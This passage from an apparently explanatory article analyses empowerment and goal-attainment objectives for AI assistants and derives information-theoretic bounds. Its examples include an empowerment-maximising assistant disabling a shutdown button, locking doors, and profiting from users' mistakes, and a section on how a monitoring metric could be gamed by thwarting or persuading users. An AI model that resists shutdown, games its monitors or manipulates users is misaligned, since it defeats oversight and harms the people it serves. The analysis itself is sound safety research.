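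Another proposal is to use power as a limit on what the assistant may do while it pursues something else, such as its user's goals. An action would be permissible if

E[−2^(−L(s′))] ≥ −2^(−η · P_all(s)) / (1 − γ_r).

The right-hand side is the value of a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level forever. The assistant would have no reason to keep raising aggregate power, so it would have less to gain from lying or collecting switches.

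The limit does not solve the shutdown problem. For the person with 100 goals, suppose p is 5% and q is 1%. If both buttons start disabled, the assistant may enable the pause button but not the destroy button, as before. If the pause button already works, no action is permissible, because the person might use it and would then attain fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that similar constraints can be impossible to satisfy, and an assistant would need a further rule for such cases.

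As of October 2026, no outside researcher appears to have published a detailed critique of this objective. The closest independent criticism comes from the 2022 online debate, where some participants thought that human empowerment could be a useful part of an AI system's design but unsafe as a target to maximise, even if carefully defined. Soft maximisation and the power constraint both respond to that concern, but in the button example, an assistant under either one still disables the destroy button when it expects people to use it.

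## What goal attainment implies about empowerment: the inequalities of 2026

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proved that a person's individual power is at least as large as their empowerment in single-step decisions, under certain conditions. The person must be perfectly rational, each candidate goal must be a single outcome, with one goal for every outcome, and the reliability exponent ζ must equal 1.

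### One step and a perfectly rational person

A perfectly rational person who wants outcome s′ takes the action most likely to produce it. Individual power is therefore

P_ind = log₂ M, where M = Σ max P(s′ | a).

The maximum is over actions a and the sum is over outcomes s′. The proof that empowerment cannot exceed log₂ M has four steps:

1. Divide each outcome's highest probability by M. The results add up to one, so they form a probability distribution q over outcomes.
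2. No action can make an outcome more likely than its highest probability, which is M · q(s′). The logarithm log₂ [P(s′ | a) / q(s′)] is therefore never more than log₂ M.
3. Mutual information is an average of logarithms like this one, but with the actual overall distribution of outcomes in place of q. The actual distribution gives the smallest average of any, so mutual information is at most the average with q.
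4. Mutual information is therefore at most log₂ M however the person chooses their actions, and so is its maximum, empowerment.

In the room with two switches and two lamps, M is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and q gives each lamp a probability of ½. The logarithm in step 2 is 0.85 when the intended lamp lights and −2.32 when the other one does. Empowerment is the probability-weighted average of these values, 0.53 bits, while individual power is the larger value, 0.85 bits.

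The mathematics predates its application to human power. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) studied how much an eavesdropper can learn about a secret from a side effect, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes. Their measure, maximal leakage, has the same formula as log₂ M. They proved that it is at least the channel's capacity, and noted that the underlying inequality between leakage and mutual information was already known. In the two-lamp room, someone who sees only the lamp can guess which switch was pressed with probability 0.9 of being right, compared with 0.5 without seeing it, an improvement by a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

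This comparison also explains why individual power can be much larger than empowerment. Issa and colleagues point out that capacity counts only the messages a receiver could reconstruct reliably, whereas leakage counts any advantage in guessing. If each switch lit its own lamp only 55% of the time, a perfectly rational person would have 0.14 bits of individual power but only 0.007 bits of empowerment. The two measures are equal when each switch always lights its own lamp.

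For exponents above 1, Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is at least

max [MI(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) · H(S′ | A)],

which is empowerment with a penalty for noise. In the two-lamp room at ζ = 2, this is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits, well below the individual power of 0.70. Without the penalty, the inequality can fail at ζ = 2. With switches that work 70% of the time, empowerment is 0.12 bits and individual power is −0.03.

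Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold over several steps for a suitable set of goals. One case follows directly from the one-step result, because a complete plan, which fixes an action for every possible history, can be treated as a single action and a complete trajectory as its outcome. Closed-loop empowerment is the capacity of the channel from plans to trajectories. So if every trajectory is a candidate goal and there is no discounting, a perfectly rational person's individual power at ζ = 1 is at least their closed-loop empowerment. The walker who steps left or right twice can follow any of four trajectories with certainty, and so has 2 bits on both measures.

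The requirement of perfect rationality is a serious limitation, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. The person who presses the intended switch 70% of the time has 0.40 bits of individual power and 0.53 bits of empowerment, so the inequality fails. In this room it fails for anyone who presses the intended switch less than about 78% of the time. The inequality can also fail if the candidate goals leave out some outcomes. If the only candidate goal is to light lamp 1, even someone who always presses the intended switch has just −0.15 bits of individual power.

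### A chain that allows for human error

The inequality of August says that an ideal person with high empowerment also has high individual power. For an assistant that aims at goal attainment, it would be more useful to know the reverse, and to know it for people who make mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved such a result in a preprint dated 4 November 2026. It connects the two measures through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's hidden goal G and the trajectory S:

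MI(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S).

Goal revelation is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. With N equally likely goals, it is at most log₂ N. If the person acts the same way whatever their goal is, it is zero.

The result is a chain of four quantities, all for the same starting state:

B ≤ MI(G; S) ≤ MI(A → S) ≤ E.

B is a lower bound that depends only on individual power and the number of goals. MI(A → S) is the directed information from actions to states under the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals. E is closed-loop empowerment.

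The chain needs these assumptions:

- The observer considers all N goals equally likely. The person has one goal, which does not change while the observer is watching.
- The goals are disjoint, meaning that no trajectory attains two of them, and the person has not attained any goal at the start.
- The interaction lasts a fixed, finite number of steps, and a goal counts only if the person attains it in that time.
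- The person, the assistant and the observer all see the full state.
- The assistant does not know the goal, and its policy depends only on the state.

Of the three inequalities, only the floor requires the goals to be equally likely and disjoint. The chain doesn't require the person to be rational, because it uses whatever goal-conditioned policy the model contains.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that Anthropic's Claude derived the mathematics, drafted the text and wrote the code for this preprint, while one author set the direction and chose which results to keep. Fresh instances of Claude and Google's Gemini then looked for errors, and the authors take full responsibility for the paper. The proof is short and relies mainly on two established theorems, so readers can check it themselves.

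### From attainment to revelation

The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses the person's goal from the trajectory. If the trajectory attains one of the candidate goals, the observer guesses that goal. Otherwise, the observer guesses a fixed default goal. Because the goals are disjoint, this rule always gives exactly one guess.

Whenever the person attains the goal they are pursuing, the guess is correct. For each goal, the observer is therefore right with a probability of at least C, the person's capability for it. Discounting can only make C smaller than the probability of attainment, and raising C to an exponent above 1 can only make it smaller still. Averaged over N equally likely goals, the guess is correct with a probability of at least

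c = 2^(P_ind) / N.

At ζ = 1, c is simply the average capability.

*Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, uses the probability of a wrong guess to bound uncertainty. If the observer has guessed the goal, someone who knows the true goal could reveal it in two steps. They would first say whether the guess was right, which takes h(e) bits on average, where e is the probability of an error and h(e) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities e and 1 − e. If the guess was wrong, they would then say which of the other N − 1 goals is the true one, which takes at most log₂ (N − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty about the goal is therefore at most h(e) + e · log₂ (N − 1).

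The error probability is at most 1 − c. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the original log₂ N bits gives the floor:

B = log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) · log₂ (N − 1).

This formula applies when c is above 1/N, the success rate of random guessing, and B is zero otherwise. The floor is therefore positive exactly when individual power is positive, and it reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

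The guest in the cold hotel room might want it either warm or cool. To get whichever they wanted with certainty, they would need at least one bit of influence over the temperature, and to get it 95% of the time, they would need at least 0.71 bits. If the heating always comes on, the guest's capabilities are 1 for warm and 0 for cool, so the average is ½ and the floor on their influence is zero.

A higher exponent weakens the guarantee. For the perfect chooser in the two-lamp room, B is 0.53 bits at ζ = 1 but 0.30 bits at ζ = 2. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect, because it also reduces c from 0.90 to 0.81. The guarantee is therefore strongest with an exponent of 1 and no discounting.

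Goals that the person cannot attain also lower the floor, although they leave individual power unchanged. Suppose the person can attain 32 of the 100 goals on a list with certainty and the other 68 not at all. Individual power is 5 bits, but the floor is only 1.2 bits, because the observer considers the unattainable goals just as likely as the others. Empowerment does not depend on the list, so anyone who only wants a lower limit on empowerment can delete the 68 goals, which raises the floor to 5 bits.

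The argument fails when goals overlap. The earlier list has five near-identical versions of "lamp 1 is lit" and one of "lamp 2 is lit". The perfect chooser has a capability of 0.9 for each, so the formula would give a lower bound of 1.88 bits, which is impossible because one press of either switch can carry at most one bit. When lamp 1 lights, the person attains five goals at once, and the observer cannot tell which one they were pursuing.

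Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make goals disjoint by counting only the first one the person reaches. If the hall and the kitchen are both candidate goals, someone who has to cross the hall to get to the kitchen is not counted as attaining the kitchen. The floor remains valid but may be much lower than necessary.

Even with disjoint goals, raising individual power raises the floor on goal revelation but not necessarily goal revelation itself. Suppose switch 1 always worked, while switch 2 worked 80% of the time and otherwise lit lamp 1. For a perfect chooser, the average capability would be 0.9 and the floor 0.53 bits, but goal revelation would be 0.61 bits. If both switches worked 90.5% of the time instead, individual power would be slightly higher and the floor would rise to 0.55 bits, but goal revelation would fall to 0.55 bits.

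### From revelation to directed information

The middle inequality means that the trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit. This seems obvious because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. But the usual proof requires that the goal adds no information about the trajectory once the actions are known, which is false when people respond to what they see.

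Suppose a coin lands at random, and a person says "yes" if it shows the side they wanted and "no" otherwise. An observer who sees only the coin learns nothing about which side the person wanted, but one who also hears the answer can work it out. Knowing the person's action, which here is the answer, therefore links the goal to the outcome, even though the person had no effect on the coin.

Massey, who introduced directed information, also proved a theorem that avoids this problem. It concerns a message, a channel's outputs, and a sender who can respond to earlier outputs. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) restates the theorem. In the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the goal is the message, the person is the sender, and the trajectory is the output.

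The proof considers one step at a time and asks how much the goal and the actions together tell us about the next state, given the earlier states. One can split this information in two ways:

- Start with the actions, then add the goal. The goal contributes nothing, because the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the actions.
- Start with the goal, then add the actions. The goal contributes what the next state reveals about it, and the actions contribute whatever is left.

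Both ways must give the same total. Adding up all the steps gives

MI(A → S) = MI(G; S) + MI(A → S | G).

The last term is the directed information that remains for someone who already knows the goal. It is never negative, so goal revelation cannot exceed directed information.

The first split depends on the assistant not knowing the goal. Suppose an assistant could read the person's mind and always lit the lamp they wanted, while the switches did nothing. The person would have a capability of 1 for each lamp, and the trajectory would fully reveal their goal, but their empowerment would be zero, so the chain would fail. An assistant that learns the goal from the person's earlier actions does not cause this problem if the state records those actions, because the person then influences the outcome through the assistant. An assistant that learns the goal from a source outside the model, such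 as a conversation the week before, could make the chain fail.

### From directed information to empowerment

The last inequality holds because closed-loop empowerment is defined as the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the possibilities.

The actual behaviour must average over all the goals the person might have, so it can depend on their past actions even when the policy for each goal does not. Suppose a room has two lamps, each with its own switch, and the person presses a switch twice, always choosing the one for the lamp they want. To someone who does not know the goal, the first press is equally likely to be either switch, but the second is certain to repeat the first. The chain of inequalities therefore needs a definition of empowerment that maximises over policies that can depend on past actions and states, as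 the closed-loop definition does.

Kim (2008), in *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback*, proved that for the channels he studied, the maximum directed information per step is, in the long run, the fastest rate at which a sender who sees the outputs can transmit messages reliably. Empowerment is a similar limit on how much a person could signal through their environment, whether or not the signals would bring about anything they want.

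### The chain in the two-lamp room

For a single press at ζ = 1 with no discounting, the values in bits are:

| Person and room | P_ind | Floor B | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the intended switch | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Presses the intended switch 70% of the time | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
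| Lamp 1 lights whatever the person presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the perfect chooser, the observer guesses wrongly one time in ten, so the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The chooser wants each lamp half the time and so presses each switch half the time, which also achieves the maximum in the definition of empowerment. All four quantities in the chain are therefore equal. The one-step inequality also applies to the chooser, so empowerment lies between the floor of 0.53 bits and the individual power of 0.85.

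The 70% chooser gets the lamp they want with probability 0.66, so the observer is wrong 34% of the time. A 0.66/0.34 split has an entropy of 0.925 bits, which leaves a lower bound of 0.075 bits. Goal revelation has the same value because the room is symmetric. Directed information does not change, because this person also presses each switch half the time overall and each press affects the lamps as much as before.

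The person who guesses and the person for whom lamp 1 always lights have the same individual power, 0 bits, and the same floor. The guesser has influence but cannot use it to get what they want, while the other person has no influence. We can therefore infer little about a person's empowerment from low individual power.

### Influence that goals do not explain

The equation from Massey's theorem divides the difference between empowerment and goal revelation into two parts:

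E − MI(G; S) = [E − MI(A → S)] + MI(A → S | G).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the part in square brackets the *capacity margin*, the influence that the person could exercise but does not. The other part is *goal-blind influence*, the effect of actions that the person's goal does not explain, such as mistakes, experiments and random choices.

For the 70% chooser, the margin is zero and the entire 0.46-bit difference is goal-blind influence. This person's random presses change which lamp lights, so they count as influence though they often light the wrong one. Directed information under actual behaviour is a form of effective empowerment, the quantity that Myers and colleagues trained their assistant to increase. An assistant with that objective could therefore earn reward from a person's mistakes.

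The margin can be large even when a person always attains their goal. Suppose the guest with sixteen coloured lights sometimes wants red and sometimes blue, and always gets the right one. Empowerment is 4 bits, but the guest's choice uses only 1, so the margin is 3 bits. A person who pursues one of N goals without any randomness uses at most log₂ N bits, however much influence the environment offers.

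Goal-blind influence is zero if the person's policy for each goal is deterministic. Once we know the goal and the earlier states, their actions contain no further information, so everything the actions transmit is information about the goal, and directed information equals goal revelation.

### Why a goal can stay hidden

Goal revelation falls short of log₂ N when the observer remains uncertain about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify two causes. The person may behave the same way for different goals, or different behaviour may lead to outcomes the observer cannot tell apart.

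To separate them, group together all goals for which the person would act identically in every situation that could arise. If K is the group that contains the person's goal, then

H(G | S) = H(G | K) + H(K | S).

The first term on the right, which the preprint calls *goal-policy aliasing*, is the uncertainty about the goal that would remain if the observer knew exactly how the person was behaving. The second, *policy-trajectory ambiguity*, is the uncertainty about the behaviour. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the trajectory can reveal at most one bit about the goal, however skilfully the person acts.

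The person who guesses between the switches acts the same way whichever lamp they want, so their full bit of uncertainty is aliasing. The perfect chooser's remaining 0.47 bits are all ambiguity, because the wiring sometimes lights the wrong lamp. The 70% chooser also has no aliasing, since their probabilities depend on which lamp they want. They have 0.925 bits of ambiguity, about half from the wiring and half from their own random presses. An assistant could reduce the wiring's share by repairing the wiring, but the guesser would gain nothing from the repair unless they also learned which switch was which.

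When goals are disjoint, aliasing also limits attainment. Two goals in the same group lead to the same probabilities for every trajectory, and no trajectory can attain both, so the two capabilities add up to at most 1. If the goals overlap, aliasing may be harmless. Someone who wants a warm room and someone who wants to dry their clothes can both get what they want by turning on the heating.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated these quantities for 50,000 randomly generated one-step decisions, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a candidate goal, and the simulated person always took the best action for their goal. The averages at ζ = 1 were:

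| Quantity | Average, in bits |
|---|---|
| Individual power | 1.23 |
| Empowerment | 0.59 |
| Goal revelation, equal here to directed information | 0.50 |
| Floor | 0.27 |
| Uncertainty from ambiguity | 1.69 |
| Uncertainty from aliasing | 0.14 |

The chain held in every case, as the theorem requires. On average, the floor was a little over half of the actual goal revelation. Two or more goals shared a best action in a third of the decisions. When exactly two of the five goals shared one, aliasing was 0.4 bits, because the goal was one of those two with probability 2/5 and the observer then had one bit of uncertainty left.

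Ambiguity dominated because random transition probabilities make most actions unreliable. If actions were perfectly reliable and the person always chose the best one, there would be no ambiguity. The simulated person also knew exactly what each action did. A real person who doesn't know how their options differ may act the same way for many goals, so aliasing could be far more common among real people than in the simulation.

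## Where empowerment and goal attainment come apart

A person needs some empowerment to attain their goals, but they may have a lot of it and still be unable to attain anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a board of useless switches. They also prove that a person's behaviour can perfectly reveal a goal they never attain. Both examples are small enough to check by counting.

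### The toggle board

Human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states an environment can be in. Someone may care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. Empowerment counts every difference the person could make, including those they don't care about, such as where the dust lies.

In the example, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board with seven toggles. At each of three steps, they can try a door, flip one toggle or wait. Each room is a candidate goal, and the person stays in any room they enter. The assistant can either make the toggles work and keep the doors locked, or unlock the doors and freeze the toggles.

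If the toggles work, each step has eight distinguishable outcomes, because the person either flips one of the seven toggles or changes nothing. Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories. The person can bring about any of them with certainty, so closed-loop empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

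| | Toggles work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment by the 2005 definition | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each room | 0 | 1 |
| Individual power | −∞ | 2 bits |

The 2005 definition counts only final states. Three flips can leave the board in 64 patterns, while the doors can lead to five locations. Both definitions therefore give the same ranking, and an assistant that maximised either form of empowerment would lock the doors.

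The gap has no upper limit, because each additional step adds 3 bits to the board's empowerment, while the doors' empowerment grows more and more slowly. Even a board with only two toggles allows 27 trajectories over three steps, compared with 13 for the doors.

The example depends on the assistant having to choose between the doors and the toggles. If it could make both work at once, the person would have more than 9 bits of empowerment, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would unlock everything. The danger is therefore greatest where useful and useless options draw on the same limited resource, such as screen space, a budget or the assistant's time.

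The person could also use the board to send a message, for example by flipping toggle 3 to show that they want room 3. This would raise goal revelation to 2 bits, but the door would stay locked because the assistant's policy does not respond to the message.

### Why the theorem about reward does not apply

The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* guarantees a minimum average reward to a person with high effective empowerment, which depends on the behaviour the person actually follows. The toggle board's 9 bits are a maximum over all possible behaviour, so its apparent conflict with the theorem comes partly from comparing two different quantities. Someone who wants to enter a room and keeps trying its locked door has no effective empowerment, so the theorem does not guarantee them a minimum reward.

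However, this difference does not fully explain the conflict. The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses at random when all actions are equally good. If the person cares only about the rooms and knows the doors are locked, all twelve actions are equally worthless. At each step they flip any given toggle with probability 1/12 and change nothing with probability 5/12. Over three steps, this random behaviour carries 7.85 bits from actions to states, so their effective empowerment is more than twice what any behaviour could achieve with the doors unlocked. Their reward is zero, and this combination would be impossible if the theorem applied here.

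The theorem does not apply because it makes a different assumption about what people want. The environment has 640 states, one for each combination of 5 locations and 128 toggle patterns. The theorem assumes that each state has its own randomly drawn value, so a person is as likely to care about a pattern on the board as about a room. Someone who cares about patterns can use the toggles to reach the ones they prefer. Under this assumption, there is zero probability of a reward function that gives the same value to all 128 patterns in one room and nothing to any state outside it.

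The theorem concerns a long future, but more time would not resolve the conflict. If the doors stay locked, a person who wants to reach a room gets no reward, however long they flip toggles. The guarantee therefore depends on people caring about the things they can influence.

### Swapped wires

In the second construction, the person's behaviour affects exactly the things they care about, but in the wrong way. One case is the resident of the two-lamp room who still trusts the labels after someone has secretly swapped the wires. The values below are for a single press at ζ = 1:

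| | Correct wires | Swapped wires |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Capability for each lamp | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Individual power | 0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap can infer the resident's goal as well as before by guessing the lamp that did not light. Goal revelation is the overall uncertainty about the trajectory minus the average uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. Swapping the wires exchanges the two goals' outcome distributions, which changes neither term if both goals are equally likely.

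The same argument works for any number of equally likely goals and any rearrangement of their outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a slightly different example, equivalent to a room where a faulty press lights neither lamp. With correct wires, each capability is 0.9, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the trajectory identifies the goal nine times in ten and gives no information about it otherwise. Swapping the wires leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits but reduces both capabilities to zero, so no formula based on goal revelation alone can guarantee that a person has any chance of attaining a goal.

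This matters less when an agent chooses its own labels. For example, Gregor and colleagues trained an agent to learn options that led to distinguishable final states. Swapping the names of two options would have done no harm because, unlike a person who wants lamp 1, the agent had no prior commitment to what either name meant.

The resident would probably notice the swap after a few presses and start using the opposite switch, which would restore both capabilities to 0.9. A swap does more harm when people act only once or see the results too late to learn from them, as when a form goes to the wrong office and leads to a refusal months later. The harm therefore depends on how well people adapt, which researchers had already tried to use as a signal.

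### Scrambled keys and a rotated mouse

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train interfaces that turn unusual signals, such as hand gestures or eye movements, into actions on a computer. The interface has no information about the user's goal and gets no feedback about success. An obvious score is MI(x; s′ | s), which measures how much the user's command x in state s influences the next state s′. But scrambling the keys of a keyboard would leave this score unchanged, because each key would still type exactly one character.

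Their remedy was to add the information that flows from the state to the command:

MI(s; x) + MI(x; s′ | s) = MI(x; (s, s′)).

They assume that an unintuitive interface makes people's commands noisier, because people get confused or try one command after another to see what works. A person who understands the interface should respond to similar situations in similar ways, which makes the first term larger. That term is large only if commands also vary overall, so an interface cannot score well by frustrating people until they always give the same command.

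The remedy does not help in the two-lamp room. The room is always dark when the resident presses a switch, so the state carries no information about which switch they choose. The extra term is zero, and the score is 0.53 bits for both sets of wires. The formula can also favor random typing on the keyboard that motivated it. If every key types a different character, the change on the screen identifies the key, so the total score is the entropy of the key presses, which is highest when the typing is random. The case for the remedy therefore has to come from tests with people.

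Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to existing data from people who typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. The data covered more than 540,000 time steps in five tasks. The score predicted users' success in four of the five, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In every task, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score.

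One set of Lunar Lander data initially gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured influence on the final state instead. They acknowledge that choosing the right delay requires knowing how far ahead users want to have influence. They could check their choice against the game's true rewards, but someone using the score for an unknown task could not.

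In a new experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their movements by a hidden angle. Each participant tried five random angles for ten rounds each. They also used an adaptive interface that searched up to 30 angles for the one with the highest score. After half an hour of training, the adaptive interface did much better than random angles. The score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how close people kept the cursor to the target.

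For most participants, the search ended near either 0 or 180 degrees of rotation. At 180 degrees, the cursor moves in exactly the opposite direction, much as if two wires were swapped, and the score did not reliably distinguish this from a normal mouse. This did little harm because people could adapt. One participant said they did the opposite of what they normally did, and found 90 degrees the hardest.

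The participants' ratings were less encouraging. Participants agreed much more strongly that the interface had improved over time when it was adaptive than when it used random angles (5.83 against 3.33 out of 7). They also felt more in control of the adaptive interface (4.92 against 4.08) and agreed more that it responded as they expected (4.75 against 4.17), but neither of these last two differences was significant. The experiment did not include an interface trained on influence alone, so it cannot show how much the extra term contributed.

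In a final test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to convert the distances between his thumb and fingers into thrust. After 200 rounds, he usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed. This shows that the method can work without an obvious starting point, but the only player was an expert who had helped design it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose goal-attainment capability as an alternative because it falls when someone scrambles an interface, whether or not users become noisier. But it doesn't fall when the wires are swapped if the resident is wrongly modelled as knowing about the swap. Empowerment relies on an assumption about how confusion affects behaviour, while goal-attainment capability relies on a more detailed model of behaviour, which could also be wrong.

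### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the swapped wires were chosen as extreme cases, so they cannot show how often the measures disagree in ordinary environments. The 50,000 random decisions from the previous section give some idea. On average, goal revelation was 85% of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also grouped the decisions into 1,000 environments of 50 states each and compared how the measures ranked the states in each one.

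| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same state ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not given |

The floor always rises with individual power in these environments, so both rank the states in the same order. The last row therefore also compares empowerment with individual power. The correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power rank about 79% of pairs in the same order and the other 21% in opposite orders.

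Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. The disagreements also tended to be small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of states on goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked above 98% on empowerment.

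The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. It was higher when each action usually led to the same outcome, rising from 0.75 to 0.81 with five goals and eight actions.

The set-up also makes the two measures more likely to agree. It has no equivalent of the useless toggles, because every outcome is a candidate goal, or of the swapped wires, because the simulated person never makes a mistake. Each decision lasts only one step, so useless influence has no time to build up. Real environments have far more details that nobody cares about, and people often misunderstand their options. The correlations are therefore probably higher than they would be in practice, though the simulation cannot show by how much.

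### A floor from interaction logs

Calculating individual power requires a model of what people would do if they had other goals. An operator who wants to know whether the users of a deployed system are losing control has a record of what happened instead of such a model. For this purpose, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived a second lower bound on goal revelation, the *satisfaction floor*.

The calculation cuts the record into periods in which the user pursues a single goal. It then needs two numbers. The success rate p is the share of periods in which the user attained the goal they were pursuing. The chance rate q is the average number of candidate goals attained in a period, whether or not the user wanted them, divided by N. If users pursue all N goals equally often, then

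MI(G; S) ≥ p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

To see why this works, suppose an analyst pairs each trajectory with a randomly drawn goal instead of the user's real one, and let q be the success rate in this shuffled record. If users' goals had no effect on trajectories, the actual success rate p would equal q. The further p is from q, the more trajectories must depend on users' goals, and the formula converts this difference into bits. The formula ignores everything about the trajectory except whether the user succeeded, so true goal revelation may be higher than its result.

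In the two-lamp room, exactly one lamp lights, so q is ½. For a resident who always presses the right switch, p is 0.9 and the floor is

0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The satisfaction floor allows goals to overlap, unlike the floor based on individual power. The individual-power formula gave an impossible 1.88 bits for the earlier list of five near-identical versions of "lamp 1 is lit" and one of "lamp 2 is lit". With the same list, the success rate is still 0.9, but the chance rate rises to 0.68 because lighting lamp 1 satisfies most of the goals. The satisfaction floor is 0.20 bits, below the true goal revelation of 0.31 bits.

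### What the operator has to record

An operator would need the following data:

- a fixed list of candidate goals, and a rule for dividing the record into periods with one goal each;
- a label for each period that shows which candidate goals the events satisfied, which a program can produce if each goal corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the record;
- the goal that the user was actually pursuing in each period.

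The last item is the hardest to get because users would have to state their goals or someone would have to infer them. Researchers had hoped to avoid this by using empowerment. Finding the chance rate doesn't require knowing what any individual user wanted.

The amount of data is less of a problem. With 1,000 independent periods and a success rate of 0.9, the statistical uncertainty in that rate is about two percentage points either way. In the two-lamp room, this would put the floor between about 0.47 and 0.60 bits. Wrong labels could cause much larger errors, which more data would not remove.

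The formula can also give a false result when some goals are more common than others. Suppose every guest in a hotel wants a warm room, the heating always comes on, and the list of goals contains "warm" and "cool". The success rate is 1 and the chance rate is ½, so the formula gives 1 bit, even though the guests have no influence over the temperature. An operator can correct for moderate differences in how common the goals are by calculating the success rate for each goal separately and averaging the results. But if nobody ever asks for a cool room, the record contains no evidence of what would happen if someone did.

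### Above or below chance

The satisfaction floor cannot detect the swapped wires on its own. After the swap, the success rate is 0.1 and the chance rate is still ½, so the floor is

0.1 log₂ 0.2 + 0.9 log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.53 bits,

exactly as before. The formula measures how far success is from chance in either direction. A monitor must therefore also check whether p is greater than q. In the working room, success is 40 percentage points above chance, and in the rewired room it is 40 points below. Both numbers are already available, so the check costs nothing.

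The floor measures how much outcomes depend on users' goals, so an operator also has to look at the success rate to interpret a floor of zero. If a system satisfied every candidate goal in every period, p and q would both be 1 and the floor would be zero, even though every user would get what they wanted. On the toggle board, where nobody attains their goal, p and q are both zero, and so is the floor.

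Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present the satisfaction floor as a possible way to detect gradual disempowerment, but do not test it on real logs. They also say it should be used only for monitoring, not as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. Some forms of corruption are easy to see from the formula. With two goals, a system that always gave people the opposite of what they wanted would score 1 bit, the same as one that always gave them what they wanted. With the four rooms, a system that always sent people to a wrong room would score 0.42 bits, while one that left them in the hall would score 0.

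Rewarding only success above chance would remove the incentive to make people fail, but a system could still influence the data. In the hotel, an assistant could persuade every guest to ask for a warm room. The formula would then give 1 bit, even though their requests would still have no effect on the heating.
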